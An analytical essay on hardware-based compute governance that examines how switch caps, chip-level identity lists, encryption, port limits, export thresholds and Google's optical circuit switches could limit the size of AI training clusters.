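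The network between UltraServers is a version of Ethernet called Elastic Fabric Adapter, which uses top-of-rack switches and further layers of switches above them. Patel and colleagues report that the main components in those switches come from Broadcom and Marvell. Each chip in an UltraServer can send 200 gigabits per second through this network, 25.6 times less than over its direct links. For the 16-chip server, Patel and colleagues give a maximum of 800 gigabits per second per chip, while AWS lists 3.2 terabits per second for the whole server, or 200 gigabits per chip.

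A cap in the Ethernet switches could therefore divide the cluster into groups of 64 chips. The 64 chips in an UltraServer can normally send a combined 1.6 terabytes per second to the rest of the cluster. Scher and Thiergart suggest a limit of one megabit per second for a group, which would reduce this by a factor of about 13 million.

The cap would also have to cover other connections, because each 16-chip server has a 100-gigabit link to Amazon's general network and an 80-gigabit link to storage. Patel and colleagues say that chips do not normally use these links to exchange data during AI work. They add that the network cards on both links measure traffic accurately enough for Amazon to bill customers for it, so counting the bytes would not require new technology.

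A slow cable could also form this boundary. The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes replacing fast cables between racks, such as InfiniBand, with connections of about 100 megabytes per second. But a Trainium2 UltraServer occupies two racks, so disconnecting every fast cable between racks would split its torus into groups of at most 32 chips, while Nvidia's 72-GPU racks would remain whole. A rule based on the number of chips would affect the two designs more evenly.

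The argument about directly connected chips therefore applies inside a torus, and its importance depends on the torus's size. A cap on the switches around an UltraServer would leave 64 chips working at full speed, half as many as in the 128-GPU group that Scher and Thiergart used for their estimate. The same cap around a TPU v3 pod would leave 1,024 chips working at full speed, eight times as many as in that group, and the pod contains no packet switch that could divide them further.

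## The case for limits in the chips themselves

Every message between chips leaves through a port on one chip and enters through a port on another, whether the chips are in a TPU v3 pod, a fat-tree, an Amazon UltraServer or a torus whose racks Google joins with optical circuit switches. A limit in the ports would therefore work in all of these fabrics, and nobody would have to trace every cable that leaves a permitted group.

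Chips can also check identities in a way that switches can't. A chip's port, like the ports on the switches and network cards that O'Gara and colleagues describe, receives information only about the device directly connected to it. But because chips create and use the data, the sending chip can attach a proof of identity that the receiving chip can check, however many devices lie between them.

A requirement on AI chips would also affect few other products. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023.

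The limit would have to cover every port, including the PCIe connection to the server's main processor. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding a delay to that connection to make it less useful as a way around the limit.

### Tying chips to a group

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, introduced the fixed set in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* in January 2024. According to Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the paper's subtitle refers to technical solutions that would exempt chips from US export controls. The idea was partly an offer to manufacturers, who could sell a chip more widely if its hardware limited how buyers could use it.

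Kulp also co-wrote the later paper by O'Gara and colleagues, which describes how a fixed set would work. The chips come as one unit, and the limit on outside connections relies on a root of trust, a protected piece of hardware that can be depended on to confirm that nobody has altered the system. The chips test themselves for changes, such as new firmware or an extra chip in the unit, and stop working if they find one.

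O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap, which does not require choosing the group in advance. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks another chip's identity before exchanging data with it. Suppose a technician connects chips A and B with a cable. In a typical scheme, A sends B a random number, and B signs it with a private key that never leaves B's hardware. A checks the signature with B's public key, which a certificate links to B. If the signature is valid and A has not reached its cap, A adds B to its count and starts exchanging data with it.

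Only a trusted body, such as a regulator, could raise the cap. The chips would check the current cap from time to time and restrict or end communication if the regulator had lowered it. A government could therefore sell chips with a high cap and reduce it later, which a fixed set doesn't allow. But attackers could target the channel for changing the cap, and O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether anyone can build one that a moderately well-funded attacker couldn't easily bypass.

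### Why a limit of six neighbours does not work

O'Gara and colleagues describe the adjustable cap both as a limit on the total number of interconnected chips and as a limit on how many chips each chip can communicate with. Only the first limits the size of a torus.

A cap of six direct neighbours per chip would allow a 64-chip UltraServer, Google's 4,096-chip TPU v4 machine and a million-chip torus with 100 chips along each side, because each chip has six direct neighbours in all three.

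Lowering the cap doesn't help much. With four neighbours per chip, an operator can build a two-dimensional torus of any size, like the ones in Google's TPU v2 and v3 pods. With two neighbours, the chips can form a ring of any length. Only a cap of one would limit the size of the cluster, and it would allow nothing larger than a pair of chips.

A regulator could try to count every chip whose packets reach a given chip, however far they travel. A limit on that number would restrict an all-to-all, because each chip in a 4,096-chip torus receives packets from the 4,095 others. It would not restrict an all-reduce around a ring, because each packet crosses one link and each chip receives packets from only one other chip, even if the ring has 1,000 chips. In the four-chip ring described earlier, for example, D's gradient for the fourth weight reaches B only as part of a sum that A has calculated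 and sent.

This loophole also exists in a fat-tree, where chips can run the same ring all-reduce through switches. Software could also pass all-to-all traffic from neighbour to neighbour by having each chip store the data and resend it as its own, though this would be slower than forwarding it in the routing hardware.

A closed list of identities does limit the cluster's size. Every chip in the group holds the same list and exchanges data at full speed only with chips on it. Members can pass sums among themselves any number of times, but none belongs to a second group, so none can relay the sums to other chips at full speed. A closed list of 64 chips therefore allows a cluster of at most 64.

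The list has to be identical for every chip in a group. If each chip in a ring of 1,000 had its own list of the 63 chips nearest to it, every chip would stay within a limit of 63, but the lists would overlap and a sum could still travel all the way round the ring. The fixed set avoids this because its groups do not overlap. An adjustable cap avoids it only if the chips can determine the size of the whole cluster.

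To establish that size, each chip could sign a list of its direct neighbours, and the chips could combine these lists into a map. Google's software already builds such a map at the start of a job, but without signatures that would convince a regulator. If an operator left out part of the cluster, the map would have a gap where chips listed neighbours that had signed nothing. Each chip would then have to stay locked until the map was complete and within the cap. O'Gara and colleagues list as an open question how to use the identities of individual chips to control how many of them connect.

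### Which identities a chip must check

Even a closed list can leave gaps if the chips check it against the wrong devices. Suppose a rule allows groups of 64 chips in the 512-chip torus made of eight of Google's cubes. In the simplest method, each chip checks only the next hop, the device at the other end of the cable. Each cube would then refuse fast connections through its 96 outer ports and become a separate group.

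This works as long as the next device is another AI chip. But in an UltraServer, chips also communicate through network cards and Ethernet switches. A chip may recognise its own server's network card, but the card's identity doesn't show which chip will finally receive the data. Checking only the next hop also prevents a permitted group from using chips in two separate parts of the torus, because traffic between them would have to pass through chips not on the list.

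Chips could instead forward packets for anyone but accept data for their own use only if it came from a chip on their list. Several groups could then share one torus without exchanging data. Ordinary addresses don't prove identity, so the receiver would need another way to verify a packet's origin, and the sender would need another way to verify its destination.

The most secure rule would check the next hop, the origin and the destination. Checking the next hop would keep undeclared devices off the direct links, and checking the origin and destination would cover traffic that passes through switches, network cards or other groups' chips. The list of allowed next hops would have to include any outside chips that are allowed to forward the group's traffic, but the list of allowed origins and destinations would contain only the group's own members.

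### Encrypted links

O'Gara and colleagues suggest enforcing such a list by encrypting everything that leaves a high-performance AI chip and controlling who receives the keys. A chip without the right key could receive the packets but not read the gradients inside them.

In a torus, the destination address would have to stay readable so that chips along the way could forward the packet. The rest of the packet could remain encrypted from origin to destination. Encrypting each link separately would be less effective, because every forwarding chip would decrypt the data and encrypt it again. A chip outside the permitted group could then read everything it forwarded.

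Handing out keys is harder in large groups. If every pair of chips has its own key, a group of 64 needs 2,016 keys and a group of 4,096 needs about 8.4 million. A single key for the whole group is simpler, but anyone who extracted it from one chip could let any number of other chips join. The regulator must also make sure no chip holds keys for two groups at once. A chip that moves to another group would have to erase its memory first, or it could take the old group's gradients with it.

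Some of the hardware already exists. Nvidia's H100 has dedicated circuits that encrypt PCIe traffic for confidential computing, which keeps data hidden even from the owner of the machine. O'Gara and colleagues expect that extending this protection to several GPUs would require similar circuits on NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs. Customers who want to protect their models from theft may therefore pay for much of the hardware a regulator would need.

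Speed is a harder requirement, because a TPU v4 chip might have to encrypt 300 gigabytes per second across its six links while decrypting as much. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if manufacturers don't add the necessary circuits, chips could occasionally challenge one another to prove their identities, though this would be less secure. An operator might be able to redirect data between challenges.

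### Limiting the speed of a port

A chip could also limit how much data it sends. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the H100 already has counters for NVLink and PCIe traffic. But the counters are meant for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them weak protection against an operator who wants to cheat.

Another problem with a counter at the port is that, in a torus, much of the traffic it counts may belong to other chips. In an all-to-all on a 4,096-chip torus, a packet crosses an average of four links along each of the three axes, or 12 in total, so 11 of every 12 bytes that leave a chip's ports are passing through from other chips. In a 64-chip torus, the average is about three links, so two-thirds of the traffic is passing through. In a ring all-reduce between neighbours, by contrast, every byte comes from the chip that sends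 it.

The effect of a limit therefore depends on the communication pattern. Suppose a rule lets each chip send 12 gigabytes per second through all its ports together. The chip could use the full amount for its own data in an all-reduce, but only about one gigabyte per second in an all-to-all on the 4,096-chip torus. If several groups shared the torus, one group's traffic could also use up the allowance of another group's chips.

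A counter between the chip's memory and its built-in switch would avoid this, because it would measure only the data the chip itself sends. But it would not limit the size of the cluster, because a larger ring barely increases the data each chip sends in an all-reduce. For the model with eight billion weights described earlier, a limit of one gigabyte per second would make the exchange take 30 seconds with 16 chips and 32 seconds with 1,000.

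Such a limit would also slow communication inside the permitted group unless it applied only to data leaving the group, and then each chip would again need a list of the group's members. The chips would also have to share one allowance. Scher and Thiergart's suggested limit of one megabit per second, divided equally among 128 chips, would give each chip less than one kilobyte per second.

### The US export threshold of 2022

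US law has already used the speed of a chip's ports as a test, though for a different purpose. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) began requiring a licence to export certain advanced chips to China. Officials would refuse most applications by default. The requirement applied only to chips that met two tests.

The first test was whether the chip could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. The figure included traffic in both directions across all the chip's inputs and outputs, except traffic with volatile memory, which holds the data a chip is working on. Exporters had to use the highest speed that the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. The rule also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the necessary speed, so a software setting that kept a chip below the threshold would not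 have exempted it.

The second test concerned processing performance, which exporters calculated by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The threshold was 4,800, which a chip could reach with 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

The speed test did not depend on how the chips were connected, and the rule named TPUs as well as GPUs. TPU v4's six links reach exactly 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. Trainium2 can send 640 gigabytes per second over its direct links, or 1,280 counting both directions. These figures alone would not have brought either chip under the rule, because a chip also had to meet the performance test. But they show that a regulator can measure a torus chip's ports the same way as those of a GPU that connects to switches.

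The rule limited which chips companies could export, not how many a buyer could connect. Its threshold was also far too high to prevent large training runs. A chip with just under 600 gigabytes per second of total bandwidth could send almost 300 in each direction, more than twice the 131 that a whole group of 128 GPUs needed to exchange gradients while training Llama 3.1 405B.

A chip needed a licence only if it met both tests, so a manufacturer could avoid the requirement by slowing the links and leaving the processing performance unchanged. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* reports that Nvidia continued to sell slightly weaker chips to Chinese customers.

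The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old tests a year later. A data-centre chip now fell into the most restricted category if its processing score was at least 4,800, whatever the speed of its links. A chip with a score of at least 1,600 also qualified if it had high "performance density", or performance relative to its size. This second test was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to match the restricted ones.

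The Bureau explained that chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training advanced AI and that some offered "nearly comparable" training capability. This is probably why it dropped the transfer rate from the new control text, which contains only processing performance and performance density. However, in its reply to one comment, the Bureau wrote that it was keeping the transfer rate.

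The 2022 rule is therefore a precedent for measuring bandwidth at a chip's ports, but not for limiting a cluster through them. Export rules and such limits could still work together. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes allowing some countries to buy additional chips if the US government has certified the chips' security. A regulator could require a closed list for that certification.

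### Replacing broken chips

Chips in large clusters fail regularly, and O'Gara and colleagues expect this to be a particular problem for the fixed set. If the list can never change, the group shrinks with every failure. A torus is especially vulnerable because one failed chip can stop all 64 in a Trainium2 UltraServer.

A regulator could solve this by signing a new list that replaces the broken chip's identity with its replacement's. But an operator might report healthy chips as broken, obtain replacements and use the old chips elsewhere. The regulator would have to collect the chips reported as broken or disable their keys. It could put an expiry date on every list, so that a chip missing from the next list would soon lose its connections.

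Under a treaty, several governments might have to approve each change. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes hardware that accepts an update only after enough of the designated parties have authorised it. Waiting for approval could leave an expensive group of chips idle. Adding a few spare chips to the original list would avoid the wait, but the operator could also use the spares to enlarge the cluster.

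### Protecting the chips from their owners

The owner of an AI chip can open it, attach probes and try to extract its keys. Petrie and Aarne distinguish two kinds of protective enclosure. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that somebody has opened it. A tamper-responsive one permanently disables the chip before an attacker can extract the keys or get around the rules.

Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for AI treaties, much as nuclear inspectors rely on detecting violations. This is reasonable if the aim is to find out later whether a country cheated. It is less convincing for a cap meant to prevent a training run, because the run might finish before the next inspection. Petrie and Aarne say that guarantees about a chip's future use require tamper-responsive protection.

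A successful attack on just one chip could defeat a closed list. Suppose an attacker obtained two groups' keys and put them in one chip with links as fast as TPU v4's. With three links to each group, this chip could carry 150 gigabytes per second in each direction, enough for the two groups to exchange Llama 3.1 405B's gradients at full training speed. A cap on processing would be harder to defeat this way, because the attacker would have to unlock every chip whose extra computing power they wanted to use.

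Making the enclosures more sensitive could cause more false alarms. If a false alarm permanently disabled one chip, the rest of a torus might have to stop until somebody replaced it. Petrie and Aarne therefore require false alarms to be rare.

### Chips that lack the feature

Adding a new circuit to future chips would not limit the chips that companies already own. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add such a feature to all their leading designs. Older chips would then remain useful for developing the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if manufacturers had started in October 2026, the change would be complete between mid-2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne expect it to take longer if the stock of computing power grows more slowly.

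They also consider adding protective hardware to existing machines. One promising option is to replace a server's network card with a secure version that checks all the traffic passing through it. This could control traffic leaving an UltraServer, but not traffic on the direct links inside it or inside a TPU v3 pod.

Firmware would be faster to change. Chips with Secure Boot run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so the owner can't replace it as easily as ordinary software. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes an update that would disable a chip unless it had a current licence from a regulator. Some existing chips could support this within a year if they already have the necessary security features.

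Such a licence determines whether a chip works, not which chips it can communicate with. But a regulator could renew it only after inspecting the cluster and confirming its size. Petrie and Aarne describe a similar arrangement, in which a chip receives a new licence only after auditors have evidence that its owner followed the rules. Requiring inspections for renewal could limit the size of a torus without new hardware in its ports, though an operator might rewire the cluster between inspections.

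### How far the technology has come

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms for AI governance on a four-point scale. The two lowest ratings are "speculative", for concepts with no clear path to implementation, and "requires R&D", for plausible ideas without working prototypes. Ansari gives a "requires R&D" rating even to counting a chip's calculations, which would be simpler than controlling its connections. Ansari places enforcement built into hardware among the least mature mechanisms and cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to come into widespread use. By then, chip manufacturing may be spread across more companies and countries, which would make the feature harder to impose.

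Supporters reply that the basic techniques are already in everyday products. The think tank CNAS (2024) points out that hardware protections stop people from installing unauthorised apps on iPhones, and that Google uses similar technology to check remotely whether anyone has compromised the chips in its data centres. These examples make the individual parts of a chip-level limit more credible. But an iPhone only has to check its own software, while a torus would need thousands of chips to agree on who belongs to the group and enforce that list at hundreds of gigabytes per second, without losing much performance or stopping whenever a chip fails.

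## Whether an optical circuit switch can enforce a cap

Google's optical circuit switches could divide a TPU v4 pod into smaller machines by connecting only a permitted number of racks to one another, because every direct link between two racks passes through one of these switches. The switches are already in place, whereas a limit inside the chips would take years to reach most of the machines in use. They also sit outside the chips, where an inspector can reach them. But they don't process the data they carry, and anyone who controls their software can rearrange the connections.

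### How two mirrors join two fibres

*Mission Apollo* (Urata, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes Palomar, the switch that Google designed for its data centres. A grid of small lenses turns the light from each incoming fibre into a narrow beam. The beam bounces off a mirror in one array, then off a mirror in a second array, and into the chosen outgoing fibre. Each mirror is a tiny gold-coated plate that tilts about two axes when the switch applies a voltage. Two mirrors are necessary because the beam has to reach the right fibre at the right angle.

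To join port 5 on one side of the switch to port 80 on the other, for example, the control software sends a command to the switch's processor, which looks up the voltages for that pair. Palomar has 136 ports on each side, so it stores settings for 18,496 possible pairs. The voltages tilt the two mirrors roughly into place. A camera then takes a picture of the mirrors, and the switch adjusts them until as much light as possible gets through. Data can then travel in both directions until the software changes the connection.

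The camera cannot monitor the traffic. *Lightwave Fabrics* (Liu, Urata and colleagues, 2023) reports that the camera uses a separate beam at a wavelength of 850 nanometres, while the data travels at about 1,300 nanometres, and optical filters keep the two apart. The pictures show where the mirrors point, but they look the same whether a link is idle or carrying gradients at full speed. Google is developing a larger switch that will also monitor the quality of each link. That could help an inspector find a bad connection, but link quality can be measured without reading the data.

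Because the switch only reflects light, it works at any data rate. Google has used the same optical layer with equipment running at 40, 100, 200 and 400 gigabits per second. Google saves money by keeping the switches when it replaces the equipment around them. But the switch also has no part that could limit a link to a lower speed.

### Moving a mirror and reconfiguring a job

Commercial optical switches typically take 10 to 20 milliseconds to make a new connection, and Urata and colleagues attribute this delay to both the mirrors and the control software. Other designs are faster. *Flux* (2026), a study of how to schedule optical circuits during training, reports switching times of microseconds or nanoseconds for switches built from silicon photonics, which guide light through channels on a chip. *SHORTCUT* (2025) lists a 128-port prototype that takes seven microseconds to switch.

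The devices at each end of the fibre also have to detect the new link and start using it, which can take much longer. *Opus* (2026), a study of optical switching in GPU clusters, measured each part of the delay on a small test system. The switch took about 25 milliseconds, and the optical link had recovered within about 200 milliseconds. The network card's firmware then needed about six seconds to report that the link was ready. *RADICAL* (2026) tested an experimental switch with no moving mirrors. The optical change took less than a millisecond, and most of the delay again came from other parts of the system, namely the network cards, the transceivers (which convert between electrical signals and light) and the control software. TPU links do not use ordinary network cards, so the six-second delay may not apply to Google's machines.

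To reconfigure a whole job, Google's software has to choose racks, test the machines and work out routes for the data, as well as set up new links. *SHORTCUT* reports that operators typically change their optical connections before a job begins or between phases of communication, because switching during an exchange would delay it.

Even the longest of these delays is short for a regulator's purposes, because a large training run can last for weeks and an operator could wait several minutes for a new arrangement. An inspector who found a pod divided into small groups would know only how it was arranged at that moment.

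### The 6,144 optical links of a TPU v4 pod

A TPU v4 pod has 64 cubes with 96 outward-facing ports each, which makes 6,144 optical links. These links connect to 48 switches, each with 128 ports in use and eight spare ports for tests and repairs.

Each face of a cube has 16 links, and Google connects each link to the same switch as the link in the same position on the opposite face. The 96 links of a cube therefore form 48 pairs, and each of the 48 switches receives one pair from every cube.

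Each circuit through a switch joins two of the 6,144 links, so a fully connected pod has 3,072 circuits, 64 in each switch. Counting the links in the torus gives the same total. A torus of 4,096 chips with six ports each has 12,288 links. Each of the 64 cubes contains 144 of these links, or 9,216 in total, which leaves 3,072 between the cubes.

Within one switch, each cube has an outgoing side and an incoming side, and every circuit joins the outgoing side of one cube to the incoming side of another or of the same cube. The switch's setting is therefore a list that gives the next cube for each of the 64 cubes. If the list leads from cube 1 to cube 2, from cube 2 to cube 3, and so on until cube 64 leads back to cube 1, all the cubes form a single ring. If every cube leads back to itself, the switch only closes rings within each cube.

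When all 48 switches have that last setting, the pod consists of 64 separate tori of 64 chips each, and no light passes from one cube to another. Jouppi and colleagues call this kind of separation "air gapped", and Google uses it to keep different customers' jobs apart.

The switches can't divide the pod into groups smaller than a 64-chip cube, because copper cables and circuit boards connect the chips inside each cube. Larger groups have to be multiples of 64, so a regulator who wanted a limit of 100 chips would have to accept 64 or 128.

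Many jobs would fit within a limit of 64 chips. In a one-day sample of TPU v4 jobs from November 2022, Jouppi and colleagues found that 43% of the slices (the sets of chips Google assigns to jobs) had 64 chips or fewer. About 8% had between 2,048 and 3,072 chips, and a training cap would mainly be aimed at jobs of that size.

### From a request to a finished torus

Suppose a user asks for 512 chips in an 8×8×8 torus. Zu and colleagues describe what happens next:

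1. Borg, Google's scheduling system, puts the request in a queue and later proposes eight idle cubes. They can be anywhere in the pod.
2. Pod Manager, the program that controls the optical switches, reads the proposal. It gives each cube a position in a 2×2×2 arrangement and works out which cubes are neighbours.
3. Pod Manager translates this into pairs of ports. Each of the 48 switches needs eight circuits, so the job needs 384. Pod Manager compares them with the connections already in place and sends commands only for those that have to change.
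4. The switches tilt their mirrors, and Pod Manager confirms to Borg that the connections are ready. If a port has failed, Pod Manager rejects the proposal and Borg suggests other cubes.
5. Borg sends the job to the machines, which first run a health check that includes a small sample workload. The software library described earlier then checks the shape of the torus and sets the routes.

Only Pod Manager sets the connections between cubes. It runs on its own servers, separate from Borg and from the users' jobs. It looks up where each port leads in a database of the pod's cubes, switches and cables. Jobs smaller than a cube skip the second, third and fourth steps.

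A cap would be simplest to add at the second step, where Pod Manager already rejects proposals that the hardware cannot carry out. Google could make it also reject any proposal for more than a permitted number of cubes. The check would have to be automatic. Zu and colleagues report "many tens of thousands" of connection changes per pod per day, far too many for an official to approve one by one.

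### What each kind of switch can enforce

The table compares an ordinary packet switch with an optical circuit switch like Palomar.

| Function | Packet switch | Optical circuit switch |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict which ports connect | Yes, through forwarding rules | Yes, each port connects to only one other at a time |
| Identify chips | Partly: it reads addresses, but these do not prove identity | No, its settings contain only port numbers |
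| Count data | Yes, at each port | No |
| Throttle bandwidth | Yes, to a set rate | No, a circuit carries the full rate or nothing |
| Log changes | Yes, along with traffic totals | Yes, but only changes of connection and faults |
| Disconnect | Yes | Yes, by moving a mirror or cutting its power |

An optical switch is therefore suited to limiting how many chips share direct links. It can enforce this limit without measuring anything, because it sets up no circuit between cubes in different permitted groups.

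A low bandwidth limit is hard for an optical circuit switch to enforce. One TPU v4 link carries 50 gigabytes per second in each direction, 400,000 times the one megabit per second that Scher and Thiergart suggested for a whole group, so leaving even one link between two cubes would exceed their limit. The switch could connect the link for short periods, but to keep the average within the limit, the link could be connected for only about 0.2 seconds a day. That might suit an occasional transfer of known size, but not a service that has to answer users all day.

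Questions and answers can instead use Google's packet-switched data-centre network, which each cube reaches through its 16 host computers, one for every four chips. Google replaced the top layer of this network with optical switches but kept the packet switches below. A workable cap would therefore use optical switches to cut the direct links between groups, and packet switches or separate limiters to restrict the remaining traffic.

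Without the second part, developers could still train across the boundary. Jouppi and Swing (2023) report in *A Machine Learning Supercomputer With An Optically Reconfigurable Interconnect and Embeddings Support* that Google trained its language model PaLM on 6,144 TPU v4 chips in two pods, which exchanged data over the data-centre network. According to Liu and colleagues, the direct links have 50 to 100 times the bandwidth of this network. Dividing a pod would therefore slow large training runs but not prevent them. Google's newest training chip, TPU 8t, has a similar split, with optical switches inside the pod and a separate network called Virgo between pods, according to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

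The switch cannot identify chips. Its settings may show that port 5 leads to port 80, but only the cable database records which cubes are attached to those ports. If the database is wrong, an accurate log of the switch's connections can still lead to wrong conclusions about which cubes were connected.

As with packet switches, no single switch can show how large a group is. Suppose one switch joins cubes A and B, and another joins B and C. Each switch connects only two cubes, or 128 chips, but together they connect three cubes, or 192 chips. Finding the true size requires combining the circuit lists from all 48 switches. A computer can do this easily, since there are at most 3,072 circuits, but the lists must be complete and all describe the same moment.

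Assigning every cube to a group in advance would avoid this. Each switch could hold the same list of groups and block any circuit between cubes in different groups. It would not need data from the other switches, because no combination of permitted circuits could join two groups. This is the optical equivalent of the closed list described earlier, with cubes in place of chips.

### Whether the division would bind the operator

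Whether an optical circuit switch can enforce a cap depends on whom the regulator wants to restrict. A customer who rents TPUs through Google Cloud controls the software inside the job, including the routing tables, but not Pod Manager. Rewriting the tables cannot create a path that the mirrors don't provide. By 2023, Google had set aside eight TPU v4 supercomputers for cloud customers, and it treats optical separation between customers on the same supercomputer as a security feature. A cap in Pod Manager would therefore work well against customers, as long as Google also limited traffic over the data-centre network. But a regulator who trusts Google to run this cap could just as well ask it not to rent out slices above the cap.

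If Google is the party under restriction, the same cap depends almost entirely on Google choosing to comply. Google designed the switches and has had tens of thousands of them made. It also writes their software, runs Pod Manager and maintains the cable database. According to Urata and colleagues, Palomar runs Linux and shares most of its management software with Google's packet switches. Google's engineers can change all of this, and need to do so for ordinary maintenance.

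A lock inside the switch would be stronger. The switch could accept only firmware that an independent body had approved, and refuse circuits that broke the rule. This would take the decision away from Pod Manager, but it would require a new or modified switch. Google is both the manufacturer and the user of Palomar, so a regulator couldn't rely on an independent supplier to install the lock. (Other companies sell optical switches, so this could differ for their customers.)

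Even a perfect lock would control only the fibres that run through the switch. An operator who can change the cabling could bypass the switch and join two cubes with an ordinary fibre. Packet switches in a fat-tree would give a regulator more control, because the network cannot run without them, whereas the chips in a torus forward the data themselves and keep working if the switches are removed.

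### What Google gains from the switches

An operator who replaced the optical switches with fixed cables would even save money at first. Liu and colleagues compared ways to connect the 4,096 chips of a TPU v4 pod. Relative to a pod with fixed optical cables, optical circuit switches would raise the cost by 6% and power use by 1%. Google's packet-switched data-centre network would raise them by 24% and 10%.

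Jouppi and colleagues report that the optical switches, fibres and transceivers together account for less than 5% of the finished machine's capital cost and less than 3% of its power. One Palomar switch uses at most 108 watts.

In return, Google can use far more of its chips, mainly because it can work around failed host computers. Jouppi and colleagues measure this as "goodput", the share of the pod that can do useful work. They find that with fixed cabling, each host must be available 99.9% of the time for reasonable goodput. With optical switches, goodput is still fair for most slice sizes when hosts are available only 99% of the time.

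An example from Liu and colleagues illustrates the difference. Suppose an operator wants to run jobs of 1,024 chips, a quarter of the pod, and each host is available 99.9% of the time. Each job needs 256 hosts, and the chance that all of them are working is 0.999 to the power of 256, or about 77%.

With fixed cabling, the pod is permanently divided into four quarters, and one failed host disables its whole quarter. At least one quarter is intact more than 99% of the time, but at least two are intact only about 96% of the time. Liu and colleagues require 97% availability, so the operator can count on only one job, and goodput is 25%.

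With optical switches, the operator can build each job from any 16 working cubes. Three jobs need 48 of the pod's 64 cubes, so they can run with as many as 16 cubes out of service. A fourth job would need all 64 cubes to work. Goodput is therefore 75%, three times as high as with fixed cabling.

These results come from models, which sometimes disagree. For hosts available 99% of the time, Jouppi and colleagues give a goodput of 75% for slices of this size, while Liu and colleagues give 50%. The advantage also depends on job size. For slices of 2,048 chips, goodput is only 50% even with optical switches, because the operator needs some spare cubes and the remaining cubes are too few for a second slice.

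Operating data supports the general point. Zu and colleagues compared Google's older pods, which have fixed cables, with TPU v4 pods. Availability fell steeply in the older pods as jobs approached 1,024 chips, but stayed high in the v4 pods for jobs of up to about 3,200 chips.

The switches also let Google change the shape of a slice. Liu and colleagues report that a language model with 70 billion parameters trained 3.3 times as fast on 4,096 chips in a 4×4×256 torus as in their fixed baseline, a 16×16×16 torus. A model with 35 billion parameters trained 1.5 times as fast in another shape. A third, with 150 billion, gained nothing because 16×16×16 was already its best shape. An operator who knew in advance which model it would train could get much of this speedup with fixed cables by choosing a good shape for them.

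A rule that applied only to optical switches would make flexible pods harder to run but would not affect pods with fixed cables, like Google's TPU v2 and v3. Losing flexibility would be a serious problem for a cloud company with thousands of different jobs. It would matter less to an operator that wanted one large machine for one long training run, though every failed host would then stop the run until somebody repaired it. On average, 0.08% of the machines in a TPU v4 pod fail each day, or almost one of the 1,024 hosts.

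### What inspectors would have to establish

Since the operator controls both the software and the cables, inspectors would need their own evidence about each. They would first have to confirm that all 6,144 optical links end at the ports recorded in the database, and that no other fast link leaves a cube. Google's monitoring software already compares the cables with the database constantly. *Experimental Evaluation of an SDN Controller for Open Optical-circuit-switched Networks* (2025) cites a method by Anazawa and colleagues for verifying the layout and quality of fibres in data centres with optical circuit switches. A method for finding honest mistakes may not catch an operator who is trying to mislead inspectors, so the measurements would have to come from equipment the inspectors trust.

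The check would have to cover all 48 switches. Each one has links from every cube, so a single unchecked switch could connect the entire pod in a ring, with full-speed links between neighbours. Still, 48 is a manageable number, since Jouppi and colleagues estimate that a pod connected by InfiniBand would need 568 packet switches.

Inspectors could also examine the switches without shutting down the pod, by removing one at a time, opening it, checking its firmware and returning it. This is possible because 95% of jobs use the routing option that works around a missing switch. With one switch out of service, the workloads that Zu and colleagues measured ran between 0.5% and 8.6% slower.

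Something would have to prevent or reveal unauthorised changes between visits, and a signed configuration could do this. The regulator would sign a list that assigns each cube to a group, and every switch would check the signature before accepting the list. Pod Manager could then rearrange cubes within a group as often as needed, but the switches would reject any circuit between groups. Only a change to the groups would need a new signature.

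For this to work, the regulator would have to know that each switch runs approved firmware, that its signing key is secure, and that the switch cannot return to an expired list. When a new list takes effect, every switch would also have to break its old circuits before any switch makes new ones. Otherwise, a cube that moved from one group to another could briefly have links to both.

A log could replace the lock if the regulator wanted only to detect violations. The log would have to record where the mirrors actually pointed, not just the commands the software sent. The cameras in Palomar could supply that information, provided the operator could not alter the images or the program that interprets them.

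The mirrors hold their positions only while the switch applies a voltage, so cutting the power breaks the links. This would help enforce a cap, because a switch that detected tampering could disconnect the cubes by turning off its mirrors. Some other optical switches, including robotic ones that move fibres between sockets, keep their connections when the power fails.

Part of the switches' value is that Pod Manager can replace a failed cube with any idle cube in the pod. Signed groups would prevent this. Spare cubes in each group would help, but they have the same drawback as spare chips in a closed list. The regulator could instead limit only the size of each group and let any cube join. The operator would keep almost all of the flexibility, but no single switch could check the rule, so a trusted program would have to combine the settings of all 48 switches before approving a change.

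A regulator who wanted a permanent limit of 64 chips would not need the optical switches. Technicians could disconnect each cube from them and join its opposite faces with 48 short cables to form the same closed torus. An inspector could check the cables by eye, and software could not reroute them. Securing the optical switches is worthwhile only if the permitted groups are larger than one cube and have to change over time.

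## How much training fits in a fabric without packet switches

If a rule covered only packet switches, the largest machines it left untouched would be single TPU pods. A pod in Google's Ironwood generation has 9,216 chips. At plausible efficiency, it could carry out 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications) in one to two weeks. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes that threshold. The same pod would need two to five months for 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier models, and about a year or more for the largest training runs. Developers therefore have a strong reason to join several pods, which Google does with packet switches.

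### From 4,096 chips to 9,600

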